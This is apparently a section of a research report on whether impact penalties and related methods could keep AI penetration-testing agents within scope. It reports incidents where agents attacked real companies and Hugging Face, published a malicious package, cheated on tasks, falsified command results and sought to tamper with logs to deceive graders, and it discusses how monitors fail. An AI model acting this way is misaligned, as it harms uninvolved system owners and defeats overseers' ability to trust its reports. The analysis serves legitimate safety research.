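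An inaction baseline filters out other people's activity only if the agent can predict that activity. In their first experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In later ones, they had the agent learn this from experience and assume that the environment would stay the same wherever the agent had not yet tried doing nothing. On a live network, that assumption would bring back part of the starting-state problem, because the agent would treat other people's activity as its own effect. Evaluators could run a second copy of a simulated network without the agent and compare the two, but they would have no such copy of a stranger's live network.

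Chance makes the comparison harder still. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when the person would break the vase, and it should not break the vase itself when the person would not. Its actions therefore have to be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and the researchers do not know how to make that comparison outside a simulation. Their proof that an inaction baseline prevents interference covers only environments without chance.

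Small actions can also have large, accidental consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that swings a close election by serving an undecided voter apricots for breakfast. They would still call its impact low, since nobody could have predicted the result. Their measure compares the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI, which averages over such accidents. Later formulas mostly compare particular courses of events. Lindner and colleagues warn that when small actions have large effects, this makes every action look significant. The agent then does nothing or, if the penalty weight is lowered, may cause real harm that the measure doesn't distinguish from noise. Better prediction of consequences makes the problem worse. They recommend comparing probabilities again, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that did so.

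### Many agents at once

All three baselines were designed for a single agent, but the Hugging Face incident involved hundreds. For each agent, the other agents are part of the environment, so its inaction baseline is what would have happened if it had done nothing while all the others carried on.

Comparing an agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing can be misleading when many agents cause harm together, as they did in the outage of OpenAI's package service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service fails when more than 500 agents use it at once, and 700 do. If any one of them had done nothing, the other 699 would still have brought the service down, so no agent incurs a penalty for the outage. If exactly 501 agents had used the service, each would incur the penalty for the whole outage.

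Duplicated work has a similar effect. OpenAI reports that after one agent had obtained confidential files from a Hugging Face server, agents in separate test runs reproduced the result. If the first agent had done nothing, another might have obtained the files a little later, so the first agent's measured impact could be small over a long enough rollout. But an agent that alone found a working credential could still incur a large AUP penalty at that moment.

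If the baseline were a world in which OpenAI had started none of the agents, the penalty would count their combined damage. But each agent would have little reason to stop, because the others would still cause most of the damage and its own penalty would hardly fall. Training with this penalty might be more effective, since most of the attacking agents ran on the same model and changing it would affect all of those agents. The penalty would then have to cover the agents' joint behaviour, whereas the formulas for relative reachability and AUP apply to one agent at a time.

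Armstrong and Levinstein foresaw that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and proposed using this. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would miss with only one AI's coordinate, so each AI counts its own impact as low, but together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme depends on neither AI finding out that the other is active, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident knew about one another and divided up the work.

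To prevent unwanted joint effects, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, but they call this a patch for one particular problem. Indifference would also be a drawback when one agent should stop another. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to stop others from transferring private data. Under either inaction baseline, the transfer happens by default, so an agent gains nothing by preventing it and may be penalized for how it does so. A starting-state baseline could give the agent a reason to step in if the measure counted disclosure, but the same incentive makes an agent take the sushi.

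## Telling the assigned intrusion from its side effects

A baseline represents what would have happened without the agent's actions, but not whether anyone permitted them. Suppose two servers have the same software, accounts and data, and the same connections to the rest of the network. A client has authorized an agent to break into the first server, and the second belongs to a stranger. Relative reachability averages losses over all states, so it gives both break-ins the same penalty. AUP does too, provided its auxiliary goals treat the two servers alike.

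If d is this shared penalty and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the expected task rewards, the agent compares $r_1-\lambda d$ with $r_2-\lambda d$. The penalty cancels out, so the agent prefers the server that offers more task reward. The value of λ affects only whether it breaks into a server at all.

Real servers differ, but a measure of change could easily give the assigned attack a higher penalty than an intrusion outside the assignment. A full attack on AISI's simulated corporate network takes 32 steps, whereas the research model in Anthropic's account got into a real company's web application with basic techniques.

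*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security tasks. Each task comes in versions with the same environment, goal and grading program, and only the scope statement, which sets out what the agent is permitted to do, changes. In one task, an agent with an ordinary helpdesk account has to find out whether it can read a code in a restricted support ticket. It can get the code by reassigning the ticket to itself. One version allows any means of reaching the target, and the others forbid changing a ticket's ownership. The reassignment changes the helpdesk in the same way in every version, so a measure that compares states gives it the same penalty whether or not it breaks the rules. *ScopeBench* also counts a forbidden command as a violation when it fails, although a failed command may change nothing.

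Overreach without direct harm also seems to be common. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their user's authorization in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action directly harmed safety or privacy, agents overreached at similar rates in both versions. These agents had not been trained with an impact penalty, but a penalty that responded only to harm would miss many such violations.

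Lindner and colleagues describe the general problem by splitting a complete reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat everything else. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the second part.

The substitute can fail at every value of λ. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. This penalty favours a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more of a harmless substance, such as oxygen. If λ is high, the plant doesn't operate, and if λ is low, it may release toxic waste.

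Permission matters in an intrusion as toxicity does at the plant, but it is harder to measure. A chemist can test waste for toxicity, while a server may hold no record of whom its owner has hired. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) notes that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A client who hires someone to break in wants the break-in, but a stranger would object to one that changed exactly the same things.

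### Setting the penalty weight

The simplest way to let an agent complete a high-impact task is to lower λ. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's doubt about whether the stated reward is right. A reward for returning a flag doesn't specify whose systems the agent may enter, so the designer has good reason to doubt it and should set λ high. But the assigned break-in is itself a large change, so the agent can carry it out only if λ is low.

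Using one weight, λ, for many tasks makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each flag is worth 1, and that one assignment requires a change measured at 0.2 while another requires 0.8. The agent attempts the second only if λ is below 1.25. If λ is 1.2, the agent would accept a change of up to about 0.83 to get the first flag, about four times what that assignment requires, if it found no less disruptive route.

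A penalty can still discourage break-ins that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose that breaking into a stranger's server has a one-in-fifty chance of producing the flag, and that the measure assigns the break-in 0.5 whether or not the agent finds the flag. The agent stays out if λ is above 0.04. If the assigned break-in has the same measure but a nine-in-ten chance of success, the agent still attempts it at any λ below 1.8. This improves on the plain reward, under which any chance of success outside the scope is better than stopping. But evaluators often choose tasks because they are hard. If the assigned break-in also has a one-in-fifty chance, a λ that keeps the agent out of the stranger's server also stops it from attempting the task.

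In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the highest that still let the agent do its task. Agents using the exact method had to earn the full task reward, and those using the neural network had to earn at least 90 per cent of it.

For an intrusion agent, this procedure works only if the designer can tell whether the agent completed the task properly. A capture-the-flag grader normally checks only the flag. In Caldwell and colleagues' tasks, no agent can get the flag without violating the stated scope. If a designer tuned the weight on one of them, the highest weight that still produced a flag would allow overreach. Evaluators can set such tasks by accident, as OpenAI did when it gave agents ExploitGym tasks that were probably impossible to solve as intended. Methods that calibrate λ automatically would have the same problem if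 the flag were their only sign of success.

Lindner and colleagues note that designers can also treat λ as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces a fixed limit on impact. A fixed limit may be easier to explain to a client, but limiting the total amount of change doesn't specify whose systems the agent may change.

### Exempting the task's effects

Another approach is to leave the intended effect out of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI whose only intended effect is a message. They compare worlds where the AI is on with worlds where it is off, but only those that contain the same message. To make that comparison possible, a backup system sends a random message when the AI is off. The penalty then covers everything the AI does except the content of the message. They acknowledge that the message itself has no safeguard and could be very dangerous.

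They also suggest exempting a chosen result from the penalty. In their example, an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and its owners later announce whether that stock did best. If the AI is off, the stock is picked at random, with a one in a thousand chance of success. The penalty compares worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the owners announce success. The AI can therefore make success more likely without penalty, as long as the world otherwise looks as it would have after a lucky random pick.

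An exemption for the returned flag would compare the agent's world with one in which somebody guessed the flag. Nobody breaks into anything in that second world, so the penalty still applies to the whole assigned break-in. An exemption for everything that helps the agent get the flag would include the assigned break-in, but also a break-in at an uninvolved company that the agent found useful. To exempt only the assigned break-in, the designer has to specify the permitted systems and methods, and the distinction between the task and overreach then comes mostly from that specification.

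*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a similar exemption but measures the authority an agent uses rather than the change it causes. The researchers assign each task an amount of authority reasonably sufficient to complete it, and in training they penalize only authority used beyond that amount. For a security test, sufficient authority might be full administrator rights on the client's server and none on anyone else's, and somebody has to specify both limits.

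### The future-task method

Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method doesn't need a list of exempt effects. The agent receives its task reward plus

$$\beta D\sum_i F_i V_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the probability that people will next want task i, and β sets how much future tasks count compared with the present one. D is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ at each step before that, as if each step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and in the experiments all states were equally likely to be the goal.

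The value $V_i$ depends on the agent's actual state and on the baseline state. In a deterministic environment, it is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$, where $n$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal of task $i$ from its actual state and $n'$ is the number it would need from the baseline state. So the agent gets no extra reward for making a future task easier than it would have been under the baseline.

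Under this method, the task's unavoidable effects reduce the agent's reward equally on every successful route, so they don't affect which route it takes. In the coin puzzle, a coin disappears when the agent collects it, so every successful route rules out future tasks that need the coin. Trapping a box also rules out future tasks, but the agent can avoid that by going around the box. In Krakovna and colleagues' comparison, an agent whose only extra reward was for being able to return to the starting state lost that reward when it collected coins, and it trapped as many boxes as an agent with no extra reward.

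Giving unavoidable effects a fixed penalty would help with an intrusion that requires a permanent change. The designer would have to decide which future tasks people might want done in the same environment. If the client wants its database to keep working, a break-in that destroys the database loses more future reward than one that leaves it intact. But a break-in at a stranger's server can leave just as many future tasks possible as one at the client's, and the formula does not count any new access.

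*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the extra reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. Like relative reachability and AUP, the reward therefore misses a lockout that affects only the owner. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities of future tasks from human feedback. In an intrusion, that feedback would also have to show the agent which systems belong to whom.

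### Rules for human testers

Organizations regularly hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and the two sides agree in advance on what the test may include. In the standard US guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues recommend a written plan or a document called the rules of engagement, signed by the leader of the test team and the client's senior management. The General Services Administration, another US agency, has its own template for such rules in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022).

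An organization's policies usually prohibit breaking into its systems, but signed rules of engagement give testers permission to do it. The same break-in is then an assignment rather than a violation, even though signing the rules changes nothing on any server.

Some of the rules Scarfone and colleagues recommend concern permission, and others limit impact. The last column of this table is an inference from how the penalties work.

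| Rule | Concerns | Could an impact penalty replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| List the systems that testers may and may not test | Permission | No |
| Get written consent from the owners of any other networks involved | Permission | No |
| State which activities are off limits, such as creating or changing files | Both | Partly, where the reason is the activity's effect |
| Run risky tests outside business hours or on a copy of the system | Impact | Yes, if the measure covers what users need |
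| Stop when a further action would cause damage | Impact | Yes, if the agent can predict the damage |
| Remove tools and files afterwards | Impact | Only with a baseline that rewards undoing earlier effects |
| Control how testers store, send and destroy data | Both | Only if the measure covers what people know |

Permission rules often reflect a judgement about impact. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a client that excludes its payroll database because it is too important to put at risk. The client has already estimated the damage, so the tester doesn't have to. They also tell testers to check that the public addresses on their list belong to the client. Such a check might have caught the problem in Anthropic's most serious incident, where a fictional company had the same domain name as a real one.

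Instructions for AI testers already mix the two kinds of rule. The prompt in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) limits testing to 12 ranges of network addresses and supplies a login that the agent may use only within them. The study's report template also has a section for leftovers that need cleaning up, such as test accounts. *ATOBench* (2026) restricts agents to a declared web address and bans destructive actions, denial of service and bulk copying of data.

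When a question about scope comes up during a test, Scarfone and colleagues want the testers to discuss it with a named contact at the client. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose that an agent ask its designer for guidance when the impact penalty is high. This would avoid some of the difficulty with λ, because a person would decide whether the change was acceptable. But the assigned break-in would also produce a high penalty, so the agent would have to ask about that too.

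Asking helps only if the agent interprets the answer correctly. *Beyond Automation* (2026) examined people using language models for penetration tests. In one case, a model suggested testing an out-of-scope network as one of several options, and the person picked it. The model treated this choice as authorization and continued even after recognizing that the network was not in the original scope. Some tests, such as *ATOBench*, instruct agents not to ask the user for clarification during a run.

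### The less disruptive of two routes

Even if an impact penalty can't identify the right target, it could influence what an agent does there. Suppose an agent can get the flag from an authorized server in seven steps with an ordinary account, or in five steps by taking full control and interrupting a service. The measure assigns 0.2 to the first route and 0.6 to the second, and each penalty applies once. With γ at 0.9, a flag worth 1 has a present value of about 0.48 on the longer route and 0.59 on the shorter one. For any λ between about 0.3 and 2.4, the agent takes the less disruptive route and still completes the task. Both routes are within scope, so this choice doesn't depend on information about permission.

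Two papers offer evidence that agents need this kind of restraint. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents several authorized tools, each sufficient for the task, and tested whether they chose one with more privileges than necessary or switched to a more privileged one after a temporary failure unrelated to privileges. Ordinary safety training did not reliably teach them to choose the least privileged tool. *FORTIS* (2026) found excessive use of privileges across model families. When a tool lacked an optional feature, models sometimes treated that as authorization to use a more powerful tool that had it. Both papers tested ordinary tool use, so their evidence about intrusion agents is indirect. AUP could discourage taking unnecessary privileges, whereas relative reachability would mainly discourage destruction.

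An impact penalty could also cover what a scope document omits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list everything that is off limits, so agents have to infer the rest. Scarfone and colleagues ask for unambiguous prohibitions but still provide a contact for questions.

How much a penalty helps depends on what the document leaves out. If the document authorizes an attack on a server but doesn't mention that the server holds the only backup, relative reachability would penalize destroying the backup. But if it doesn't mention that the neighbouring server belongs to another company, relative reachability would penalize breaking into that server about as much as breaking into the authorized one.

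### Cases where nobody stated the scope

The incidents in which evaluators set no explicit limits test this argument, although applying the penalties to them is again inference. In two of the three Anthropic incidents, those involving Claude Opus 4.7 and the research model, a penalty would probably have made little difference to the choice of target. The agents broke into real companies, but a successful attack on a realistic simulation could have had much the same effects. Neither agent had an easy route within its scope, so a penalty could have helped only by making it give up, and the λ required for that might also have stopped the assigned attack. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly set out the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

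The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published supports the argument better. The assignment was to get into one fictional company, but anyone could install a package from a public registry. Both main measures could penalise this method more than a targeted attack. Relative reachability could do so if the package caused lasting damage, and AUP could do so because of the access it offered. But Mythos 5 believed the registry was simulated, and it may not have had a targeted attack that worked.

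AISI acknowledges in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that some agents in the AISI incident did have a route within their scope. In those runs, a penalty could have favoured the intended solution if it counted the likely consequences of getting malware into a public project. A penalty based on actual results would have been small, since the attempts failed and, according to the AISI report that Willison quotes, caused no known harm.

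## Impact penalties for language-model agents

An impact penalty can steer an agent toward the less disruptive of two routes only if someone can compute the penalty for both. In the grid worlds and SafeLife, researchers had what relative reachability and AUP require: a description of the state, a way to estimate how well the agent could pursue other goals, and an action that does nothing. A language-model agent working through text and tools in an open environment comes with none of these.

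### Obstacles to transfer

A language-model agent sees only text, mainly the output of its own commands. Deleting a scratch file and deleting the only copy of a database can both produce an empty line, so comparing what the agent sees before and after a command doesn't measure what the command changed. Evaluators can record the state of the files on machines they control, but not on a stranger's server, where they would most need to measure overreach.

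AUP also needs the best attainable value of every auxiliary goal after every action the agent considers. The SafeLife agent spent a million steps practising one auxiliary goal, in a game with only a handful of possible moves. A command line accepts any string, and one string can be a program that performs thousands of operations, which the penalty would treat as a single action. An agent also can't practise a million times on a live network. A language model could estimate how much a command would add to its abilities, and it has been trained on enough text about computers to give sensible estimates in many cases. It is unknown how close these estimates come to the values in the formula.

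It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing, because the model has to write something at every turn. It could issue a command that waits, which lets background programs continue; ask the user a question, which brings in another person; or end the run, which gives up the flag. The designer has to pick one of these, and the choice changes the baseline.

An organization that uses another company's model usually can't add an impact penalty to the model's training. It can instead have the model propose several actions and use a separate program to score them, with the penalty included, and choose one. This leaves the model itself unchanged, and evaluators could switch the penalty off as easily as a classifier when they want to see the most the model can do.

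### Evaluators in place of auxiliary goals

Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP in this way. At each step, the main model proposes a few actions and gives each a score U for how well it serves the task. One of the candidates is a cautious default, $a_0$. Several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, then score every candidate. If $q_i(s,a)$ is evaluator i's score for action a in state s, the program chooses the action with the highest value of

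$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The sum has the same form as AUP's, with evaluators' scores replacing the values of auxiliary goals. The penalty is much easier to compute because the evaluators don't need to work out what the agent could achieve later. But AUP can penalize a stolen password before anyone uses it because it accounts for what the agent could achieve later. Here, the theft is penalized only if an evaluator detects the danger and lowers its score.

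The other change concerns the penalty weight. After each action, the program observes a loss $\ell_t$, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η is the step size. Suppose α and η are both 0.1 and λ is 0.44. A risky action has a task score of 8, the default has 6, and the evaluators' scores for the two differ by 4.5 in total. After the penalty, the risky action scores 8 − 0.44 × 4.5 = 6.02, so the program chooses it. If this causes a violation, λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, to 0.53. The risky action then scores about 5.6, so the program chooses the default.

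Each step without a violation lowers λ by 0.01. If the agent keeps facing the same choice, λ is back at 0.44 after nine steps and the program chooses the risky action again. This produces one violation in every ten steps, which is exactly the target. The agent therefore commits as many violations as the target allows when they increase its reward.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, usually about five, for their value in the game. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The researchers ran each of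 two games ten times at every setting, for 100 steps, starting with λ at zero.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | *Pendragon Rising*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
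| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets. In the first game, a 15 per cent target did not reduce the reward, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the game often rewarding ethical play. In the second, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth. Sonnet 4.5 also detected the violations, and its counts determined both the default and the loss. The zero in the top row is therefore true by definition. The experiment tests whether λ can hold the detected rate near a target, and it takes the detector's accuracy as given.

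In a second experiment, on code editing, weaker models reviewing a stronger agent's work kept the rate of deliberately inserted flaws near the target, but fewer tasks were solved.

A grid-world experiment compared an agent with an adjustable weight to one using AUP at a fixed weight. Each agent had to cross a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and entering an occupied cell harmed them. When both agents caused harm in about 23 per cent of steps, the adjustable-weight agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. In a 70-step winter trial, the fixed-weight agent once stood still for 33 steps. The adjustable-weight agent never waited more than 12 steps, but it did more harm (55 against 19).

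### What the guarantee assumes

The method comes with a proof about the average loss. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight high enough to make the program always choose the default. If the starting weight is no more than η above $\bar\lambda$, then after steps 0 to t

$$\text{average loss}\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

Even if an adversary chose every situation the agent faced, the average loss would stay within this limit. With $\bar\lambda$ at 1, η at 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound therefore allows a rate well above the target early in a run.

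The proof assumes that the program observes every loss correctly as soon as it occurs. Overman and Bayati show that random errors tend to average out and that a delay of up to D steps adds D/(t+1) to the bound. Consistent errors, such as a detector labeling violations as safe actions, do not average out. In that case, λ falls after each violation, so the program becomes more permissive as the agent overreaches.

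In the three Anthropic incidents, nobody observed the loss until long after the runs. When the delay is longer than the run, the extra term in the bound is at least 1. The average loss can't exceed 1, so the bound adds no information.

The proof also assumes that the default action never causes a loss. Stopping is a reasonable default for an intruder unless something it started continues without it, as the malicious package on PyPI did.

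Finally, the evaluators must give every other candidate a score that differs from the default's, or no weight will be high enough. The required weight depends on how well the evaluators distinguish harmful actions from the default. Suppose no action beats the default by more than 8 points on the task, and accurate evaluators would give every harmful action a penalty of at least 4. A weight of 2 is then enough. If the evaluators' errors can total 1.5 points, each penalty could be wrong by as much as 3, and the weight may have to be 8. If the errors can total 2 points, a harmful action's penalty could fall to zero, so no weight is guaranteed to be enough.

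Even when all its assumptions hold, the method controls a long-run rate, and Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for very rare catastrophes. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with one disastrous break-in would easily meet a 5 per cent target.

For offensive security, the method's main advantage is that evaluators can take permission into account. An evaluator that is given the scope can score attacks on two identical servers differently if only one is in scope, which relative reachability and AUP can't do without a similar addition. Evaluators that score only harm would still penalize the assigned attack. The absolute difference can also penalize an improvement. If the default is to stop and an evaluator scores warning a server's owner about a weakness above stopping, the warning is penalized. These are inferences from the formula, since the published experiments did not involve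 intrusion.

### Measuring unintended changes

Other recent work on tool-using agents mostly measures unintended changes without penalizing them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program marked every successful change in the agent's log that was not on the list. For example, if a user asked for a reply to a customer's email and the agent also commented on a linked internal ticket, the program would mark the comment.

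Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, with rates for individual models from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent also contained an unauthorized change. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where agents acted without asking for clarification 38.8 per cent of the time. When the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of successful runs contained an unauthorized change. In a smaller trial with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 per cent but lowered the success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

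This benchmark measures whether an agent's changes were permitted, not how severe their consequences were. It records whether outsiders could see a change, but otherwise counts a stray comment the same as a cancelled series of meetings. It also does not count reading data, so it would miss an intruder reading a stranger's database.

*Overeager Coding Agents* records more of what happens on the machine. The researchers compared the file system before and after each run and logged the agent's commands and its use of internal tools. They counted an action if the user had not authorized it and it either changed something or read from a place on a list of sensitive locations. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder of five files, and three of four coding agents deleted the only copy of some production credentials.

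Across about 7,500 runs, the rate depended heavily on the software around the model. Three products that let the model act freely had rates between 5.4 and 27.7 per cent, depending on the model, while one that asks before continuing had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent. The test's wording also affected the rate, which rose from zero to 17.1 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the researchers removed a statement of what the user had consented to. *SNARE* (2026) continues this work with 10,000 audited runs across four agent products and five models.

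*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, uses a scale that comes closer to the idea behind relative reachability. It distinguishes wasted effort from damage to a system, and damage that someone can quickly undo from damage that is permanent or requires substantial rebuilding. It also records how far the damage spread, from the code being worked on to outside systems.

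Tool providers can supply some of this information in advance. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a provider label a tool "read-only" or "destructive", though the labels are only advisory (*Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026). The labels would help little with an intruder that works mostly through a command line, because that one tool can read a file or wipe a disk.

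None of these studies concerns intrusion tasks. Caldwell and colleagues tested intrusion, but without an impact penalty, and their results show how many violations a check of the final outcome can miss. They counted violations in 558 of 1,440 runs with a stated scope. Checking the returned flag identified only 227 of these. A language model identified the other 331 from the logs, although an expert who checked 50 such verdicts agreed with only 36. In 46 of the 331 runs, the agent obtained the flag by a forbidden route but did not submit it. A run counted as a violation if it included at least one forbidden call, regardless of how severe or reversible the effects were.

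*Beyond Automation* adds cases from human-led penetration tests. In one, a user asked a model to test connections to two authorized parts of a network, and the model found another part that was out of scope and tested it too.

### When the agent thinks the target is simulated

Nobody has tested an impact penalty on an agent that breaks into systems, so how the penalty would respond to such an agent's false beliefs can only be inferred. If the penalty is computed from the agent's own understanding of events, any errors in that understanding will affect the penalty too. Claude Mythos 5 could therefore have estimated that publishing its package would have almost no impact.

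A high λ might make up for this if the agent had some doubt that its target was simulated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has an impact of 0.6 on a real company and none on a simulated one, and that the agent has an even chance of getting a flag worth 1 from either target. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the company it found online is real and a 1 per cent chance that its assigned target is. The expected impact is then 0.03 for attacking the company and 0.006 for attacking the assigned target. With any λ between about 17 and 83, the agent doesn't attack the company but still carries out the assigned attack.

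This depends on the agent having greater doubts when the target is real. The evidence from the AISI incident is discouraging, since the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified in Mythos 5's reasoning all favoured continuing the attack. Training could make this worse. If the penalty depends on the agent's estimate of how likely a target is to be real, a lower estimate earns more reward whether or not it is correct, so training would favour the belief that targets are simulated.

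Separate evaluators would weaken that incentive, because the agent would not be scoring itself. Mythos 5 also often answered correctly when asked about harm and then attacked anyway. Separate evaluators could help with this too, because in Overman and Bayati's method the program chooses the action, so an evaluator's correct answer affects the choice.

Evaluators still need correct information. In the Anthropic incidents, an evaluator that relied on the prompt would have shared the agent's mistake about internet access. The Claude Opus 4.7 runs are more promising because an evaluator reading the model's reasoning would eventually have found the statement that the system was real.

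Another approach is to treat every target as real. The agent then gains nothing by calling a registry or a maintainer simulated, since publishing the package receives the same penalty either way. But the assigned attack on a fictional company also receives the full penalty. In the example, the attacks on the real and fictional companies now both have an impact of 0.6, so any λ above about 0.83 stops both. Such a penalty can't influence the agent's choice of target, though it could still influence its choice of method.

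A designer could exempt the exercise's own systems from the penalty by listing them, so the agent's belief about those systems would not matter. But the list would have to be correct. A list of domain names could have exempted the real company that Opus 4.7 broke into.

The format of a test may encourage false beliefs. Caldwell and colleagues note that a request for a flag resembles a game. A model that recognizes this might suspect a test and be more careful, or it might cross boundaries it would respect with a real client. Their experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

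### Turner's later assessment

Turner was at first fairly optimistic about AUP. At the end of a series of posts on impact, Turner gave a 65 per cent probability that, for agents below human level, some version of AUP would solve the side-effect problem across a very wide range of real-world tasks.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that this work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. Turner had expected a longer path, through robotics and reinforcement learning, but the systems that arrived had learned general concepts from language. A robot running on such a model might break a vase by misjudging its movements, but Turner found it hard to imagine the robot understanding that someone wanted a clean room and still breaking vases to finish sooner.

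Turner still thought AUP might be useful for training language-model agents to check with their users before high-impact actions, perhaps with an added component that estimates future reward. Turner also acknowledged that simply asking an agent to check in might be enough.

The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this assessment. The agents seem to have known that the attack was out of scope, so understanding what people want did not prevent overreach. The results on checking in are more encouraging for coding agents, although in the product with the low rates, the software rather than the model determines when to pause and ask.

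## What has been tried against overreach: stated scope, network limits and training

After the July 2026 incidents, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they instruct, contain, monitor and train agents. None described any of these changes as an impact penalty, but some target the same behavior an impact penalty would, such as destructive actions and the use of passwords an agent happens to find. A few also have experimental support from security tasks, which no impact penalty has.

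### Stating the scope

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what is off limits. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this while developing their cyber ranges. When their attacking agents couldn't get into the intended targets, they turned to the cloud platform that hosted the range, its management network and the defending agent's machine. The researchers then stated in the prompt that the platform and the defender's machine were out of scope, and compared these limits to the rules of engagement for human testers. They added the exclusions as problems came up and did not report a comparison of runs with and without them.

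Anthropic's view that a clearly stated scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet is also untested. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators should now list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and phrase boundaries as instructions. If somebody has misconfigured the network, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false. In the July runs, this false statement gave the models a reason to think that whatever they reached was simulated. Anthropic has not reported a test comparing the two phrasings.

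*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compared three prompts by giving 22 models the same 23 offensive security tasks under each, and audited all 1,518 runs. The first prompt had no rule against cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the flag or solution. The third listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the first prompt to 8.5 per cent under the third.

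Under the strictest prompt, eight models still obtained flags by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to, but with only 23 runs per model per prompt, a small rise in one model could be chance. Cheating also shifted from looking up published answers on the web toward probing the evaluation infrastructure, which could do more damage.

Most of this cheating was also milder than the overreach in the July incidents, so the result doesn't show that a prompt would keep agents out of a stranger's systems. Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated replay of the AISI incident comes closer to showing this. An instruction not to attack stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples, but the replay covers only one model at one point in one run.

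OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in infrastructure attacks is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the system prompt and the software around the model together. The production prompt encourages the agent to stay within bounds, but the experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, can't show how much of the reduction came from the prompt.

### When a rule carries no cost

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told which vulnerability to use and that any other approach would fail. The reward template may partly explain why this did not stop them. An agent with an impossible task scores zero whether it follows the rule or is caught breaking it. The threat of failure therefore gives it no reason to obey, and any chance of cheating undetected makes cheating the better choice.

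The agents worked hard to avoid detection. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified command results, though all the cases they found were small tests. The agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, which they wrongly believed would check their method. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Either way, an impact penalty calculated from an agent's logs could be tampered with in the same way.

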